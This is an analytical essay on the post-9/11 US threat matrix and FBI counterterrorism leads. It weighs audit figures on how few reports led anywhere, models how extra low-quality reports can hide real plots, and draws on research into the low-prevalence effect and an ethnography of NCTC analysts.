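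The matrix seems to have become more selective over time. In May 2002 officials told The Christian Science Monitor that it listed from dozens to as many as 100 threats in five to ten pages. By 2003 it had far fewer entries but could run to thirty pages. The counts may not be comparable, but longer entries would fit the Inspector General's finding that the matrix had improved since September 2002, with more analysis of whether a threat was credible, how it related to others, and whether the group could carry it out. In a later news summary, OODA Loop reported that the daily assessment listed 25 to 50 percent fewer threats to domestic targets than it had over the previous two years. Some officials thought al-Qaeda had turned its attention to Americans in Iraq and to Europe.

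Even in early 2003, only about 10 percent of entries involved targets in the continental United States. Nearly 80 percent involved American interests abroad, and the rest had no specified target. Officials who feared a second wave of attacks at home therefore saw roughly one threat to a specific target there on a typical day.

The Independent reported, without giving a source, that 99 percent of the threats had turned out to be groundless. If the figure is right, a reported threat had on average a one percent chance of being real, which just met Cheney's threshold.

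### Trash that frightened its readers

Mudd wrote that "much of the material in the matrix was trash" and that the people reading it were wasting their time. He had thought of the matrix as a working draft that helped staff keep track of threats, but senior policymakers "saw it differently" and used it to review raw reports that he considered "below threshold" for them.

Jack Goldsmith read the matrix as head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the President on what the law allows. He took the job in October 2003 and resigned ten months later, after concluding that some of the administration's legal opinions, including those on torture, were badly flawed. In his memoir he wrote that it was hard to overstate how much the "incessant waves of threat reports" affected the judgement of the people responsible for protecting American lives. He quoted Tenet as saying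 that nobody could read what crossed his desk each day without being "scared to death about what it portended". Goldsmith thought everyone he knew who regularly read the matrix felt this way.

Goldsmith's colleagues gave similar accounts. James Comey, then deputy attorney general and later FBI director, told him that readers came to "imagine a threat so severe that it becomes an obsession". Another reader compared the experience to being stuck in a room with loud Led Zeppelin music until paranoia set in. Condoleezza Rice told the journalist Peter Baker that the matrix "had a huge effect on our psyches". Her memoir, according to a Los Angeles Times review (2011), describes an "overwhelming preoccupation" with preventing another attack, and guilt over clues that officials might have missed before the last one.

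These recollections should be read with some care, because most date from years later, when critics were attacking the decisions these officials had made under pressure and fear was a sympathetic explanation. Goldsmith is a better witness than most because he had opposed some of those decisions. Still, it's hard to say how much of the fear was due to the matrix, since Rice's guilt and the anthrax letters would have frightened people without it. Mueller and Stewart go too far when they blame the matrix for the suicide of an overworked FBI agent in 2003.

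Fear affected at least one of Goldsmith's arguments at work. In the spring of 2004, he told David Addington, Cheney's lawyer, that a proposed counterterrorism measure would be illegal. HuffPost's *A Review of Jack Goldsmith's The Terror Presidency* says Addington exploded and told him that "the blood of the hundred thousand people who die in the next attack" would be on Goldsmith's hands. Addington treated the next attack as certain, much as Cheney reportedly had in 2001, and didn't estimate how likely it was or how much the measure would help.

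Officials who read the reports could also infer a plot from very little evidence. On his last morning in office in 2009, shortly before Barack Obama's inauguration, Kip Hawley, who ran the agency responsible for airport security, read in an intelligence report that four young men had been found dead at a remote camp in Algeria, possibly after an accident with a chemical or biological weapon. Hawley wondered whether they had been practising for an attack on the crowds in Washington. He does not say in his account whether this suspicion proved correct.

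### Why nobody shortened the list

An official who removed a threat from the matrix took a personal risk. If an attack followed, a congressional committee would want to know who had crossed it off, and Graff imagines that official sitting at the "green felt witness table". Removing a false report brought no comparable reward, because nobody would notice that it was missing. Leaving it in took up a minute or two of each reader's time, and no one could blame the official for that. Shlomo Brom explained gloomy intelligence assessments in Israel in much the same way.

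Cheney's rule may have made the problem worse, but these incentives would have kept the threat matrix long without it. Fear of blame is enough to explain the Philippine e-mail.

The compilers helped readers without deleting anything. They listed the most severe threats first, and they left minor items out of the President's separate summary but kept them on the matrix. Both methods shifted the risk of misjudging a threat to whoever ranked it, but ranking a threat too low is easier to defend than discarding it.

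Around 2013 the FBI set up a formal process for ranking threats, although it still intended to follow up every tip. Two years later a review commission created by Congress criticised the process because it might neglect threats that did not yet exist. Mueller and Stewart find this criticism ridiculous. The commission had a point, since officials who rank only known threats can miss new ones. But its criticism also shows that an agency could expect little credit for narrowing its attention.

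### The case for the matrix

Robert Mueller told Congress that the matrix was meant to ensure that officials were "working off a common knowledge base". It improved on the arrangements before the attacks. Ashcroft and Mueller no longer depended on a thinner publication than the President's, and the CIA and the FBI had to put their reports in the same table. A foreign intercept and a tip to an FBI office might make sense only together, and now the same people would see both. Lieutenant General Gregory Newbold, a senior officer on the joint staff, described the sharing of intelligence after the attacks as a dramatic "fusion".

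The column for action taken may have been just as useful, because it showed readers whether anyone was dealing with a threat. Agents might seek an emergency warrant, and aides sometimes woke Ashcroft in the middle of the night for one. The Homeland Security Department might warn a factory, or the CIA might try to recruit someone inside a foreign group. Bush says he routinely asked how credible each threat was and what officials had done about it.

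In the video conferences, agencies also had a way to drop a report. An FBI official gave the Inspector General the hypothetical example of a drunk passenger who assaults a flight attendant. The agencies would discuss the incident because a disturbance on an aeroplane might be part of a hijacking. If they found a link to terrorism, they would assign tasks and return to the case in later conferences. Otherwise, they would not discuss it again. This is a reasonable way to handle weak reports if the people doing it have enough time.

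Threat information reached officials in Washington more easily than it reached FBI field offices. The FBI did not send the director's briefing to its field offices, partly because it had no way to transmit Top Secret material to them electronically. Most field offices also lacked approved storage for the most sensitive documents. Some copies of the matrix had handwritten notes showing which office should follow up a threat, but the agents there had less context than the officials in Washington who were concerned about it.

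None of these benefits required the President to read raw reports. The agencies could have shared the full list among their analysts and sent the White House only the entries that passed a first check. Mudd seems to have wanted something like this when he described the matrix as a working draft. But a first check takes time, and after September 2001 few officials wanted to explain why they had held a true report for two days while an analyst checked it.

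### Fear of what nobody had found

John Mueller and Stewart object less to the poor quality of the entries than to how officials interpreted the lack of confirmed plots. They argue that officials took it as a sign that the enemy was well hidden, when they should have considered that there might be little to find. Goldsmith, who saw the same reaction from inside the government, wrote that a shortage of intelligence anyone could act on, together with knowledge of what might happen, produced "an aggressive, panicked attitude that assumed the worst about threats".

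*Chasing Ghosts* offers strong evidence on this point, although it is a polemic that compares counterterrorism officials to witch-hunters. A few weeks after the attacks, Robert Mueller told Bush that there were 331 potential al-Qaeda operatives in the United States. By 2002, intelligence sources were telling reporters that the number was between 2,000 and 5,000. In February 2003, Mueller told the Senate that the greatest threat came from al-Qaeda cells in the country that "we have not yet identified". Two years later he was "very concerned about what we are not seeing", although, according to a secret report from about that time, investigators had not found a single true sleeper cell.

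A failed search should have made officials less worried, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that al-Qaeda has cells in the country, and that a year of searching would find one 60 percent of the time if they exist. If the search finds nothing, the chance that there are cells falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29 percent

If the search had only a 10 percent chance of success, the figure would fall to about 47 percent. An unsuccessful search can never raise the figure, because a search is at least as likely to find nothing when there is nothing to find as when there is something.

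In late 2001 officials had good reason to think they were close to the second case. The FBI had just failed to find the hijackers in time, so a few months of fruitless searching proved very little. Mueller and Stewart accept that a second wave was a sensible working assumption at that stage. By 2005, after years of well-funded searching, the same assumption needed much better support.

It is an overstatement to claim that officials could not even consider that the threat was exaggerated. Rumsfeld told the Senate that most of the reports were probably worthless, and Mudd called them trash. But it is easier to doubt individual reports than to doubt that an attack is coming, and Mudd recalled an "overwhelming dread" that the September 11 attacks were only the beginning.

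In his 2007 memoir, Tenet observed that al-Qaeda could easily send suicide bombers to half a dozen American shopping malls, and asked why it had not done so. He concluded that it had "set for themselves a bigger goal". If al-Qaeda had bombers in the country, the lack of attacks on malls would make a larger plan more likely. But the lack of attacks also made it more likely that al-Qaeda had no bombers there, which Tenet doesn't seem to have considered.

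Mueller and Stewart found the same reasoning in a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann, published two months after Pearl Harbor. Lippmann wrote that the absence of important sabotage on the Pacific coast was a sign that the blow was "well-organized" and that the enemy was holding it back for maximum effect. That month, February 1942, Franklin Roosevelt signed the order that led to the internment of almost 120,000 people of Japanese descent.

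## How many reports came in, and how many led anywhere?

Most threat reports led nowhere. Their number is harder to establish, because published figures run from fewer than 90 a day to more than 5,000. Much of the gap probably comes from people counting different things, such as telephone tips, database entries and checks by agents.

### Guardian's 108,000 entries

The fullest count comes from *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Threat and Suspicious Incident Tracking System* (2008), an audit by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. It examines Guardian, the FBI database of threat reports and suspicious incidents, which the auditors date to 2004. From July 2004 to November 2007, the FBI recorded about 108,000 potential threats, suspicious incidents and encounters with people on the terrorist watchlist. The bureau decided that the overwhelming majority had no connection with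 terrorism.

On average, about 87 entries came in each day, and not all of them were warnings. A watchlist encounter may mean only that a police officer stopped a driver whose name is on the list.

Few tips from the public led to an entry in Guardian, the FBI's threat database. In fiscal year 2006 the FBI received about 219,000 tips from the public and entered just over 2,800 resulting threats and incidents, or about one for every 78 tips. Guardian gained more than 30,000 entries in an average year, so tips from the public probably accounted for less than a tenth of them. The rest came from other agencies, local police, the FBI's existing investigations and its offices abroad.

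Information in Guardian led the FBI to open over 600 criminal and terrorism-related investigations from October 2006 to December 2007. Those investigations cover 15 months, while the 108,000 entries in Guardian cover 41, so dividing 600 by 108,000, which gives a little over half a percent, does not give a valid yield. The mistake is easy to make because the FBI cited both numbers together and gave dates only for the entries in its reply, which the DOJ Office of the Inspector General printed with the audit.

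If entries had arrived at a steady rate, about 39,500 would have come in over the 15 months, for a yield of about 1.5 percent. The real yield was probably lower, because entries rose by 51 percent between fiscal 2005 and fiscal 2006, so the later months probably had more entries than average.

The 600 figure also counts investigations rather than plots, and some of those investigations were into ordinary crimes. Agents also did some investigative work without opening a preliminary or full investigation. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reviewed 136 grand jury subpoenas and found that the FBI had obtained 119 of them this way. Most of these were meant to identify the owner of a telephone number or internet account, and Justice Department lawyers considered the practice permissible.

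Some serious threats may be missing from Guardian. When an attack seemed imminent, agents could skip the usual check and open a case at once. They were still supposed to create a Guardian record, but when the auditors tested 177 terrorism cases that lacked a Guardian reference, they found no record for 81.

### Ninety a day or five thousand?

The journalist Garrett Graff wrote that the government pursues "upwards of 5,000" leads every day. Mueller and Stewart treat 5,000 as the number of leads under way on any given day and suppose that each takes two days to investigate, so half of them are new each day. That gives about 915,000 leads a year and well over ten million since 2001.

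Graff's number is almost sixty times Guardian's daily average. Growth can't explain much of the difference, since even at 51 percent a year Guardian's average would have taken about ten years to reach Graff's number, and his book came out in 2011. But he was describing the whole government, so he may have included work by other agencies. FBI agents also use "lead" for a single task, such as asking another office to interview a witness, and one threat report can produce several such tasks.

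Calls from the public, about 600 a day in fiscal 2006, would account for only part of the 5,000. The FBI received its two millionth terrorism tip from the public in August 2008, an average of about 790 a day if the count began in September 2001.

Another possibility is that 5,000 leads were open at once but stayed open for much longer than two days. The number of new leads is then

new leads per day = open leads / average days open

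If each lead stayed open for two days, 5,000 open leads would mean 2,500 new ones a day. At 30 days, the FBI's guideline for routine threats, they would mean 167 a day, and at 58 days about 86, which is almost exactly Guardian's rate. An average of 58 days is probably too long, since agents normally dealt with urgent threats within a day or so, but two days looks much too short because auditors found hundreds of incidents that had been open for months.

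Guardian is therefore the better guide to how many reports the FBI formally checked, and the estimate of 915,000 depends heavily on a guess. The yield is low by either measure. Mueller and Stewart list 62 cases since the September 11 attacks in which Islamist extremists targeted, or apparently targeted, the United States. If there were ten million leads, that is one case for every 160,000 leads. If Guardian's average rate had held throughout, it would be about one for every 7,000 entries.

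Officials had expected to find far more. The intelligence sources who had put the number of al-Qaeda operatives in the thousands also told reporters that most American cities with sizable Muslim communities had cells, some of them "up and active". The 62 cases involved about 100 people, and almost none of the plotters based in the United States had any connection to al-Qaeda.

### Telephone numbers from the NSA

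Some of the FBI's least productive leads came from the NSA. After September 2001 the NSA eavesdropped on some Americans' international communications without warrants, and ran computer searches of telephone and internet traffic. It sent the FBI the resulting telephone numbers, e-mail addresses and names.

In January 2006 the New York Times reported that the NSA programme had produced thousands of tips a month and occupied hundreds of agents. Virtually all the tips led to dead ends or innocent Americans, according to Dawn's summary of the story, *FBI, NSA were at odds after 9/11* (2006). FBI officials had complained repeatedly that the unfiltered information was swamping investigators. Several of the law-enforcement officials who spoke to the Times acknowledged that the programme might have led to arrests or intelligence work overseas that they did not know about.

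Senator Jay Rockefeller raised the story with Robert Mueller at a public hearing a few weeks later. In the Justice Department's *Transcript from SSCI World Wide Threat Open Hearing* (2006), Mueller conceded that most leads, from the NSA or anyone else, "ultimately turn out not to be valid or worthwhile." But he said leads from this programme had been valuable in identifying would-be terrorists in the United States who were giving terrorists material support.

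Firmer evidence came in April 2015, when the government released a declassified report by several agencies' inspectors general on the programme, code-named Stellar Wind. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2015), FBI lawyers had examined a sample of the tips in 2004. A tip counted as a "significant contribution" if it had helped the FBI identify a terrorist, deport a suspect, or recruit an informant who might know about terrorists. Only 1.2 percent of the tips from 2001 to 2004 met that test. GantNews gives the period as 2001 to 2005 and adds that FBI officials still called the programme useful.

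The lawyers later reviewed all the leads that the wiretapping part of the programme generated between August 2004 and January 2006. None had helped the FBI's counterterrorism work. Robert Mueller's defence may well have been true of some earlier tips, but it doesn't fit the wiretapping leads from the year and a half before he spoke.

The 1.2 percent figure is harder to judge. If the NSA sent 2,000 tips a month and the sample was typical, about 24 a month made a significant contribution, which doesn't sound like a failure. But the lawyers' definition of a significant contribution was broad enough to include tips that led to the deportation of a suspect who had no plot. The government blacked out the passages describing the programme's successes, so outsiders cannot tell how valuable the useful tips were.

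Useless reports also harmed the people they named. emptywheel's *Did FBI Stall an IG Review of Innocent Americans Sucked Up*, a post on a national security blog, quotes the inspectors general as finding that agents had assessed many people in the United States who turned out to have no link to terrorism. The FBI kept information that identified them.

### Assessments since 2008

New Justice Department guidelines that took effect in December 2008 allowed agents to open an assessment, the FBI's lowest level of inquiry, for an authorised purpose and without any particular factual basis. The FBI told the auditors that from about that date Guardian would track how many incidents led to an investigation.

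In the first four months, from December 2008 to March 2009, agents opened 11,667 assessments of people and groups and completed 8,605 of them, according to The American Prospect. These led to 427 more-intensive investigations, or about one for every 20 completed assessments. It isn't clear whether any of those investigations ended in charges.

According to emptywheel (2011), FBI officials cautioned that about 30 percent of the 11,667 assessments were just vague tips, such as a report of a suspicious car with no licence plate number. If the same share of the completed assessments is left out, the yield rises to about 7 percent, but only because fewer assessments are counted. The number of suspects found stays the same.

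The FBI assessed 82,325 people over two years, from about 2009 to 2011, according to *F.B.I. Focusing on Security Over Ordinary Crime*, a note by the law firm Michel & Associates on records the New York Times obtained. This was about 3,400 a month, compared with 2,900 a month in the earlier figures.

More recently, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments from 2018 through 2024 (GAO 2026). That is about 18,000 a year, less than half the rate around 2010. About 14 percent of "Type I/II" assessments, the kind agents use to check a possible threat or suspect, became investigations. The bureau may have become more selective about what it assessed, or agents may have become more willing to open investigations. The figures include ordinary crime, so the share for terrorism alone could be quite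 different.

Kash Patel, the FBI's current director, said in an interview that the bureau had foiled 715 terrorist plots in the United States during 2025. If so, it foiled more than eleven times as many in one year as Mueller and Stewart could list in about fourteen, though they counted only Islamist cases. La Opinión's *FBI asegura que frustró 715 planes terroristas en EE.UU. durante un año* (2026) points out that the FBI had not published a list of the plots, explained what counted as one, or said how many led to arrests or were close to being carried out.

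A few of the plots are public, including an alleged plan to bomb businesses in southern California on New Year's Eve. But the FBI's Detroit office reported disrupting more than 200 specific and urgent threats that year, and only two plots inspired by Islamic State. If the national total of 715 includes threats like Detroit's, that office alone could account for more than a quarter of it. Without a definition of what was counted, the total can't be used to calculate what share of reports led anywhere.

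The official counts are set out below. They use different units, so they can't be added together or read as a trend.

| Period | Unit | Number | Stated result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2004 – November 2007 | Guardian entries, including watchlist encounters | About 108,000 | Overwhelming majority had no link to terrorism | DOJ Office of the Inspector General |
| Fiscal year 2006 | Tips from the public | About 219,000 | Over 2,800 Guardian entries | DOJ Office of the Inspector General |
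| October 2006 – December 2007 | Investigations arising from Guardian | Over 600 | Outcomes not stated | DOJ Office of the Inspector General |
| 2001 – 2004 | Sample of NSA tips | Not stated | 1.2 percent made a significant contribution | Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette |
| August 2004 – January 2006 | NSA wiretapping leads | Not stated | None useful | Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette |
| December 2008 – March 2009 | Assessments | 11,667 opened, 8,605 completed | 427 more intensive investigations | The American Prospect |
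| Two years, about 2009 – 2011 | People assessed | 82,325 | Not stated | Michel & Associates |
| 2018 – 2024 | Assessments opened and closed | About 127,000 | About 14 percent of Type I/II became investigations | GAO |
| 2025 | "Terrorist plots" foiled | 715 | No list or method published | La Opinión |

### Every lead, eventually

The FBI checked so many weak reports because, after the September 11 attacks, it required its staff to address every terrorism-related lead, even if that took people away from other work. FBI director Robert Mueller's instruction was "No counterterrorism lead goes uncovered." John Mueller and Mark Stewart quote an official at the bureau's National Threat Center who explained that "it's the one you don't take seriously that becomes the 9/11."

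In practice, the policy was less absolute than the slogan. The auditors also described it as a duty to investigate every credible threat, and supervisors could immediately close reports they found not credible. FBI staff evidently dealt with most calls from the public before that stage, because 219,000 tips would otherwise have produced far more than 2,800 entries.

Following up every lead took a great deal of work. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* found that field agents assigned to terrorism rose from 2,242 in fiscal 2000 to 3,255 in fiscal 2004, while those assigned to criminal matters fell from 6,896 to 6,021. Over roughly the same period, according to Mueller and Stewart, the FBI's public corruption cases fell from 2,491 to 1,438 and its organised crime cases from 7,678 to 3,685. The every-lead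 policy was only one reason for the shift, since agents also had terrorism investigations to run.

Even with the extra agents, the FBI fell behind. Staff rated each Guardian incident and normally dealt with "immediate" threats the same day, "priority" threats by the next day, and "routine" threats within 30 days. In 2007 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General looked at more than 2,450 open incidents and found that 1,621 had been open for over 30 days. New York had about 700 more, left over from an older version of the database, that had been open for more than 90 days. A supervisor there blamed a software update for reopening closed incidents, but the auditors found no such problem at the other offices they visited.

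The delays mostly affected routine reports, and the auditors were satisfied with the oversight of urgent ones. So the FBI was already setting priorities, even though its slogan implied otherwise. It dealt with the reports that looked serious and let the others wait, sometimes for months. This is sensible if the first rating is right, but a real plot wrongly rated as routine can be left waiting with the rest.

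Poor management caused some of the backlog. In Philadelphia, where a supervisor tracked every open incident on a spreadsheet and regularly briefed senior managers, all 25 incidents the auditors sampled were closed on time.

The FBI accepted all seven of the audit's recommendations. It said it was sending field offices monthly reminders about overdue incidents and rating the heads of those offices on whether they met the 30-day limit. A deadline encourages agents to close incidents quickly, but not necessarily correctly. In 2020, auditors again examined assessments the FBI had closed.

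Around 2013, the FBI introduced a system called Threat Review and Prioritization, which ranked "national threat issues" rather than individual tips. Teams sorted the issues into bands and were supposed to act on those in the top bands. This could help the bureau decide where to put its effort, but it did little to shorten the queue, because agents still had to check low-priority tips.

### Does a low yield mean wasted effort?

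Any search for something rare will mostly turn up nothing. The FBI could have had a high yield by checking only people whom an informant had seen with explosives, but it would have missed many others. A low yield alone can't show that the checks were wasteful, because that depends on whether they were worth the resources they used.

Whether checking leads is worthwhile depends on how many of the real plots would have succeeded, as well as on how many leads are real. In an example using Mueller and Stewart's numbers, two days of an agent's time cost $2,000, so checking ten million leads costs $20 billion. They estimate that the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, which killed three people, caused about $500 million in losses. If the checks prevented 62 attacks on that scale, they would save $31 billion and be worthwhile, even with only one real case in 160,000 leads. If only a third of those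 62 plots would have succeeded, the same number of real cases would save about $10 billion, half of what the checks cost.

Mueller and Stewart think few of the plots would have succeeded, because most of the plotters were incompetent. By their count, Islamist extremists killed nineteen people in the United States between the September 11 attacks and when they wrote. Defenders of the FBI can reply that the bureau's work kept the number so low. Mueller and Stewart doubt this, partly because there were no attacks in the West immediately after September 11, before governments had put most of the new measures in place.

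They also ask what would justify the FBI's whole counterterrorism budget, about $3 billion a year in 2014. They assume, generously, that the FBI removes 90 percent of the risk left by other security measures. The budget would then break even if, without the FBI, there would be six or seven attacks a year like the one in Boston, or one on the scale of September 11 every sixty years. The 62 cases suggest that the first is unlikely, but the second is much harder to rule out, and officials feared that kind of attack most.

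If checking a report takes less work, it can be worthwhile even when an even smaller share of reports lead anywhere. In September 2026 the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, said the bureau was turning to artificial intelligence to identify threats and act on them faster, according to CBS News' *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says* (2026). If the software is accurate, agents could have time to check weaker reports than before.

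In 2008 the FBI defended the checks by saying that although most Guardian entries had no link to terrorism, checking them had given agents enough grounds to open over 600 investigations. The bureau also kept reports that led nowhere, in case they proved useful later. Both are real benefits, but the auditors found no sign that the FBI measured how many hours agents spent resolving threats, or how effective that work was. Officials were reluctant to set targets for the number of threats resolved, because the number coming in varied from year to year. The auditors answered that the FBI could measure how long each kind of threat took to resolve without predicting how many would arrive.

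## How can more reports make real threats harder to find?

Extra reports make real threats harder to find when investigators can check only some of them and have no good way to choose which. Roughly forty years before anyone compiled a threat matrix, Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the think tank RAND, made a version of this argument about the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

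In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked how a country with so many warnings could have been so unprepared. American codebreakers could read top-secret Japanese messages, and officials in Washington could usually predict Japan's next diplomatic move. According to the short summary in RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), her answer was that they had missed "the signals amid the noise".

In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in which part of Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers read that message weeks before the attack. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and the officers who saw the request did not take it as a sign of an air raid.

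Anyone who reads the message today already knows which port matters. Wohlstetter wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before it. So it is unfair to count the warnings in an archive and ask how anyone could have missed them.

Her account doesn't show that officials would have done better with less information, since the codebreakers supplied signals as well as some of the noise. Whether extra reports help or hurt depends on how many of them describe real threats, how well staff can sort them, and how many investigators have time to check them.

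### Eleven plots in 200,000 reports

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 threat reports in a year, and 10 of them concern real plots, each a different one. Staff screen every report. They flag 90 percent of the real ones and wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest, which leaves 9 real reports among about 5,009. The agency has time to investigate 1,000 of these and picks them at random. On average it finds

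1,000 × 9 / 5,009 ≈ 1.8 plots

Screening helps a great deal, because an agency that picked 1,000 of the original 100,000 reports at random would find only 0.1 plots on average.

The agency then opens a new tip line, which brings in another 100,000 reports. These are weaker, and only one of them concerns a real plot. Staff screen them just as well as the others, so there are now 9.9 real reports on average among about 10,009 flagged ones. The agency can still investigate only 1,000, and the expected number of plots found falls to

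1,000 × 9.9 / 10,009 ≈ 1.0

The agency has information about eleven plots instead of ten, but finds little more than half as many.

When nearly all the flagged reports are false, the expected number of plots found is roughly

K × (s / f) × b

Here K is the number of investigations, s is the share of real reports that staff flag, f is the share of false reports that they flag, and b is the base rate. The agency found fewer plots after adding the tip line because b fell from 0.01 percent to 0.0055 percent. If the second 100,000 reports had contained ten real plots, b would have stayed the same and the agency would still have found 1.8 plots. A new source reduces the number found only if a smaller share of its reports are real than in the agency's existing sources.

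The agency would need time for more than 800 extra investigations to get back to 1.8 plots. Its real position is probably worse, because the calculation assumes that screening takes no time. If staff spend five minutes screening each new report, the extra 100,000 take up more than 1,000 working days. If the same staff also carry out the investigations, which take two days each, they have time for only about 480 instead of 1,000 and find about 0.5 plots.

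### When investigators can choose

A sensible agency prioritizes its reports rather than picking them at random, as the FBI did when it rated its Guardian incidents by urgency. In the example, investigators who can see which reports came from the tip line can leave those until last. They will still find 1.8 plots in the first batch, and the new reports will take up only the time needed to screen them.

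The extra reports can even help if investigators have a better way to rank them. Suppose that a second check of the flagged reports gives a high rating to 80 percent of the real ones and 10 percent of the false ones. Investigators take the highly rated reports first and use any time left on the others. They find about 7.4 plots on average with the first 100,000 reports and about 7.9 with all 200,000, because one more real plot can now be found and most of the new false reports have a low rating.

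But even with this ranking, a third batch as poor as the second would reduce the number of real threats found to about 5.7, because there would be about 1,500 highly rated reports and only 1,000 investigations.

An agency that followed the one percent doctrine would stop ranking reports by likelihood and go back to choosing among them almost at random, even if it had all the information it needed to choose better.

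Ranking can also fail without any doctrine, because people don't know which of their sources are useful. The Intercept's *NSA Officials Privately Criticize Collect It All Surveillance* (2015), which draws on documents that Edward Snowden leaked, quotes an intelligence analyst who tried to work out which ways of collecting telephone records mattered most, in case the agency ran out of storage and had to shut something off. The analyst had thought this was "a relatively straightforward question" but felt like giving up by the end of the day.

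### Rare targets in the laboratory

In the example, screeners catch 90 percent of the real reports, however rare they are. But psychologists have good evidence that people miss more of what they are looking for when they rarely find it.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2005. They used an artificial version of airport baggage screening, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the searches had one, and 30 percent when only one search in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

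Other researchers have since found the effect with much simpler tasks, such as looking for a T among Ls, and with mammograms, pictures of skin lesions and hazards on the road. Training doesn't seem to remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and airport screeners from the US Transportation Security Administration among the people prone to it. Wolfe and colleagues tested these screeners in a later study.

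*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners. These rates alone don't show how much the rarity of targets contributes to the misses. To measure that, researchers have to compare the same task with common and rare targets, as Wolfe's group did.

People who rarely see a target become more reluctant to report one. They miss more targets, raise fewer false alarms, and decide more quickly that nothing is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-movement studies showing that they also look at fewer of the objects in each image.

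An overloaded agency may find more real plots if its screeners are more reluctant to flag reports. Suppose the staff in the 200,000-report example flagged only 70 percent of the real reports, but also only 2 percent of the false ones. Screening would then lose 3.3 real plots on average instead of 1.1. But investigators would have only about 4,000 flagged reports to choose from, and by picking 1,000 at random they would find an average of 1.9 plots instead of 1.0. The gain depends on the staff's reluctance removing a larger share of the flagged false reports than of the flagged real ones. If tired staff flagged half as many of both, investigators would find no more plots than before.

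Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of reducing the effect. They had people search in pairs, forced them to respond more slowly, and mixed in other, more common targets. The only method that helped was giving people short bursts of searches with many targets and feedback on their performance, but it also raised the number of false alarms. Another idea is to plant known targets among the real cases, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found this no more sensitive than having two people read each mammogram.

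### Does reading reports resemble searching bags?

Targets turn up in well under one percent of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). If the unsourced claim that 99 percent of the threats in the matrix were groundless is right, real ones were similarly rare, at about the rate of the rarest targets in Wolfe's 2005 experiment.

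Readers of threat reports also have time to look again. In older vigilance experiments, people watched for something that appeared briefly and then vanished. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A threat report similarly remains available to its reader.

The differences are at least as important. A baggage screener knows what a knife looks like, and the image contains everything needed to find it. An analyst with a threat report may not know what the plot would look like, but can look up the name, ask for more detail or wait for another report. Laboratory volunteers also have little to lose by missing a target, whereas fear of blame made intelligence officers more willing to pass reports on after September 2001, the opposite of what happens in the experiments.

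Wolfe also mainly compared a common target with a rare one, so the results don't show whether analysts who already see one real report in 10,000 would become less careful if the rate fell to one in 18,000, as it does when the tip line opens. The experiments are good evidence that people search less thoroughly when they keep finding nothing, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how many threat reports an analyst would miss.

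### A thousand e-mails a day

The sociologist Bridget Nolan studied how analysts dealt with the volume of reports. She worked as a counterterrorism analyst at the CIA from 2007 to 2011. With the agency's permission, she spent time in the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) to write an ethnography, a close description of the group working there. Congress had set up the center after the September 11 attacks so that analysts from different agencies would work in one building and share what they knew. Her study became her 2013 doctoral dissertation at the University of Pennsylvania.

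Nolan (2018) spent about a year observing her colleagues and interviewed 20 of them, including 13 from the CIA, between August and December 2010. She already knew most of them. In *Ethnographic Research in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, she explains that nobody could bring a recorder into the building, so she took notes by hand and could never be completely sure that a quotation was word for word. She also left things out to protect colleagues and classified information. To limit her own bias, she used her own experiences only when others confirmed them.

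One analyst recalled receiving perhaps "a thousand emails a day" while working at the CIA's Counterterrorism Center just after the September 11 attacks. Privacy SOS's *Spy agency insiders agree*, which reproduces long passages from the dissertation, quotes the analyst as explaining that in a crisis "people will send everything to everybody out of self-defense". Everyone at least glanced at each message "out of mortal terror of missing something", but there was little room for careful thought.

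At that rate, an analyst who spent eight hours only reading messages would have less than half a minute for each. The message count is one analyst's recollection, nine years later, of the worst weeks of the period, and the analyst said "I don't want to exaggerate" before giving it. Even at a quarter of that volume, reading the messages with any care would take most of the day.

Defensive forwarding takes an officer a few seconds, but if a doubtful report goes to 200 people and each spends half a minute on it, together they spend 100 minutes. If an attack follows, the officer can say that everybody had the information. A manager told Nolan that it was safer to send things on, since "People can always hit delete."

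Nolan's dissertation describes another effect that the calculations above leave out. As information grew, the agencies added more databases to hold it, which divided the material into smaller compartments and made related reports more likely to end up in different places. Nolan found that analysts could have too much e-mail to handle and still lack the one file that mattered. The Federation of American Scientists' review quotes the dissertation on this paradox of "a deluge of complicated information" together with "a perceived lack of proper access".

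Several of the analysts wanted a smaller workforce. One said that the NCTC, if it had to exist, should be a tenth of its size. In the screening example, hiring more people helps because it increases the number of investigations. But if the new staff also write and forward more messages, some of the extra time is spent reading them. Wanting a larger workforce was the more common view in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists cites a RAND report that found there were too few intelligence personnel to fill all the positions the agencies considered valid.

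Nolan's interviews are the most direct evidence of how heavy reporting affected the people who had to read it. But twenty analysts is a small sample, and colleagues who volunteer to talk about their workplace may be unusually fed up with it. Privacy SOS belongs to the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, which wants smaller intelligence agencies and chose its extracts accordingly. The analysts describe conditions in which someone could easily overlook an important message, but in those extracts none of them identifies a real plot that was missed this way.

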